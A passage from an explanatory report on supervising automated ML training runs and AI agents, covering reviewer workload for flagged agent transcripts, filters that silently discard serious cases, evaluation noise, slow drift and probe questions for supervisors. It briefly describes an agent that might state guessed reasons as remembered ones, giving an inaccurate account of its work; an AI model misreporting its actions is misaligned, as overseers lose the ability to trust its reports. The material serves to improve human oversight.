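- 720,000 / 1,000 = 720 flags a day
- 720 × 10 = 7,200 minutes, or 120 reviewer-hours a day

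That is enough work to keep five people busy around the clock. But five would have no slack, and because flags arrive irregularly, their backlog would tend to grow. With six, the average flag would wait about six minutes, if flags arrive at random and review times vary as simple queueing models assume. Keeping six people on duty at all times takes 126 eight-hour shifts a week, or about 25 full-time reviewers before allowing for breaks and vacations.

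The result is only as reliable as the assumed rates. One flag per 100 agent-hours would mean 1,200 reviewer-hours a day. Ten minutes may also be too short to understand what an agent has been doing for several hours. One analyst at the university SOC typically took twice that long to close a ticket, even with an AI assistant. People can become the slowest part of the process, and The Decoder reports that human code review is already the bottleneck at Anthropic.

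Software has to do most of the sorting, as Anthropic's real figures show. At ten minutes each, 100,000 flagged transcripts would take nearly 16,700 hours a week to review, whereas 50 cases take a little over eight. But the software may discard something serious. Suppose 60 of the 100,000 transcripts are serious and the software passes on 40 of them along with ten harmless ones. Then 20 serious transcripts go unread every week, although the results seem excellent to the reviewer because 80 percent of her cases are serious.

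Random checks would be unlikely to reveal this. If she also spent 50 hours reading 300 of the discarded transcripts, she would have only about a 6 percent chance of finding any of the 20. She would do better to read the discarded transcripts the software ranked just below its cutoff, or to ask a colleague to plant serious cases among the transcripts and count how many reach her.

Anthropic has proposed that AI companies publish how much agent activity they monitor, how long reviews take and how often agents' behavior is flagged, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. These would be useful measures of the monitoring system, but they wouldn't show whether the reviewers understood what they read.

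### Hypothesis logs and handovers

During a long diagnosis, engineers can keep a hypothesis log that lists each possible explanation, the evidence for it, what would rule it out and who is checking it. Rejected explanations should stay in the log because, in the outages that Grayson charted, they often pointed to better ones.

Past incidents can help an engineer estimate how likely each explanation on the list is before investigating. In one month of ByteDance's largest jobs, infrastructure caused 21 of 26 hangs, while user code caused 41 of 62 illegal memory accesses (attempts by a program to use memory it has no right to). An engineer there should therefore check the machines first after a hang and the code first after an illegal memory access. These counts come from one month on one cluster, so they may not hold at ByteDance in later months, and another company would need its own.

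The log should also list the automation's explanations, marked as unproven. ByteRobust treats a fault as temporary when every test passes, but the standard GPU diagnostic catches only 70 percent of silent data corruption at ByteDance, so a job that restarts normally may still be running on a chip that produces incorrect results.

Handovers matter at least as much here as in a SOC. With eight-hour shifts, a 54-day run has 161 of them. ByteRobust also postpones non-urgent code changes until the next failure, for up to 24 hours by default, so that one restart can both recover the job and apply the changes. An engineer can approve a change in the afternoon and go home, and the change may go live at 04:00 when a machine breaks. If the job then misbehaves, the night engineer has to consider both the new machine and the new code as possible causes. The handover therefore needs to cover pending changes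 as well as completed ones.

Engineers should also record in handover notes why each workaround exists, although this practice has limits. Anthropic's engineers knew why they had added the workaround in December 2024, but they could not have recorded a compiler bug that nobody had discovered. At most, they could have left a note to run extra tests when removing the workaround.

### Quality, drift and self-reports

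Some problems in machine learning have no close equivalent in the research on analysts and on-call engineers. One is judging quality when there is no ground truth. A login either succeeds or fails, but thousands of users can disagree about whether a model's answers are worse than last week's. Evaluations supply correct answers for a fixed set of questions, but random variation in the scores hides small faults.

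Suppose a model normally answers 80 percent of an evaluation's 1,000 questions correctly, but only 40 percent of any questions sent to the wrong server. If 0.8 percent of requests are misrouted, as at Anthropic in early August 2025, the score falls by 0.008 × 40 = 0.32 percentage points. Two such runs typically differ by about 1.8 points by chance alone. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the fault, engineers would need about 245,000 questions in each run, or somewhat fewer if both runs used the same questions. When misrouting peaked at 16 percent, the drop would have been 6.4 points and easy to see, provided the test questions were routed like users' requests.

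Users can be more likely than an evaluation to detect a fault because each of them sends many requests. While the routing fault lasted, about 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. But complaints can also rise because a competitor has released a better model, so engineers can't treat complaints as ground truth either.

Slow drift is a separate problem because each step is too small to notice. Suppose a training job loses 0.1 percent of its speed every day, and an alert fires if the job is 2 percent slower than the day before. After 54 days the job would be about 5 percent slower without triggering the alert. A comparison with the first day would catch the loss after three weeks, but the first day may be a poor baseline. On Meta's cluster, midday heat made speed vary by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day, so engineers would have to compare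 speeds at the same time of day. ByteDance's engineers raised the efficiency of two jobs by 25 and 58 percent during training, and gains of that size could mask a slow decline.

Drift is also a problem for probes. An operator asked every hour whether the job has slowed in the last hour could correctly say no each time and still not know that it has been slowing for weeks.

Agents that report on their own work make perception unreliable in another way. An agent may run a training job and also write the only account of it that a busy supervisor reads, and that account can be wrong without any intent to deceive. During the Claude Code bug of March 2026, the agent kept working, as Anthropic puts it, "increasingly without memory of why it had chosen to do what it was doing." If a supervisor had asked such an agent why it had restarted a job, it might have guessed at the reason and stated it as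 if it remembered.

The closest guidance from security is Husák and colleagues' warning that an attacker can deceive a sensor. A supervisor can apply the same caution by comparing the agent's report with records the agent can't edit, such as the scheduler's log of when a job started and stopped. Those records show what ran, but the supervisor needs a separate check to tell whether it was the work they wanted, and on a research task that check may take even an expert days.

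### Six probes for a cluster supervisor

Probes transfer well to training clusters because the automation already records much of what a researcher needs to check the answers. The probes below are for a person who supervises several training runs and the agents working on them. "Run A" stands for any one run.

| Level | Probe | Answer key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which runs have restarted since your shift began? | The log of the software that restarts jobs |
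| 1 | Is run A slower than at this time yesterday? | Stored measurements of training speed |
| 2 | Run A has just hung. Is the cause in the machines or the code? | In an exercise, the fault the organizers introduced. In live work, the results of later tests |
| 2 | An agent reports that it has finished its job. Did the job do what you asked? | The scheduler's log and a colleague's separate check of the output |
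| 3 | If a machine in run A fails now, how much training will have to be repeated? | The time of the last usable checkpoint, confirmed in an exercise by removing a machine |
| 3 | Will any run need a person in the next four hours? | The incident record four hours later |

The questions need careful wording because the automation's records show what it did, but not always what was true. If ByteRobust evicts eight machines to remove a single faulty one, its log can be used to score answers to "Which machines have been removed?" but not to "Which machines are faulty?" The software's "temporary" label for a fault is also an unreliable answer key, since it means only that the tests found nothing.

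The last probe would be nearly useless in live work on a cluster as automated as Meta's. A 54-day run contains 324 four-hour periods, so if only three significant interventions occurred, an operator who always answered "no" would be right about 99 percent of the time. The probe is informative only in an exercise where trouble is common, or if researchers score hits and false alarms separately, as in QASA.

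Exercises should be practical to arrange. Wan and colleagues simulated failures of one or more machines, and of a whole network switch, to measure how quickly their software recovered. Researchers could use the same simulated failures to test the people in charge and score their answers against the list of failures.

Freezing the displays during real work would also be less risky here than in a SOC, because the automation responds first to most failures. At the rate Meta reported, there is about a 1 percent chance of an unexpected interruption during a two-minute freeze. Training could continue while the supervisor answered questions, and a colleague could watch in case the software couldn't handle a failure.
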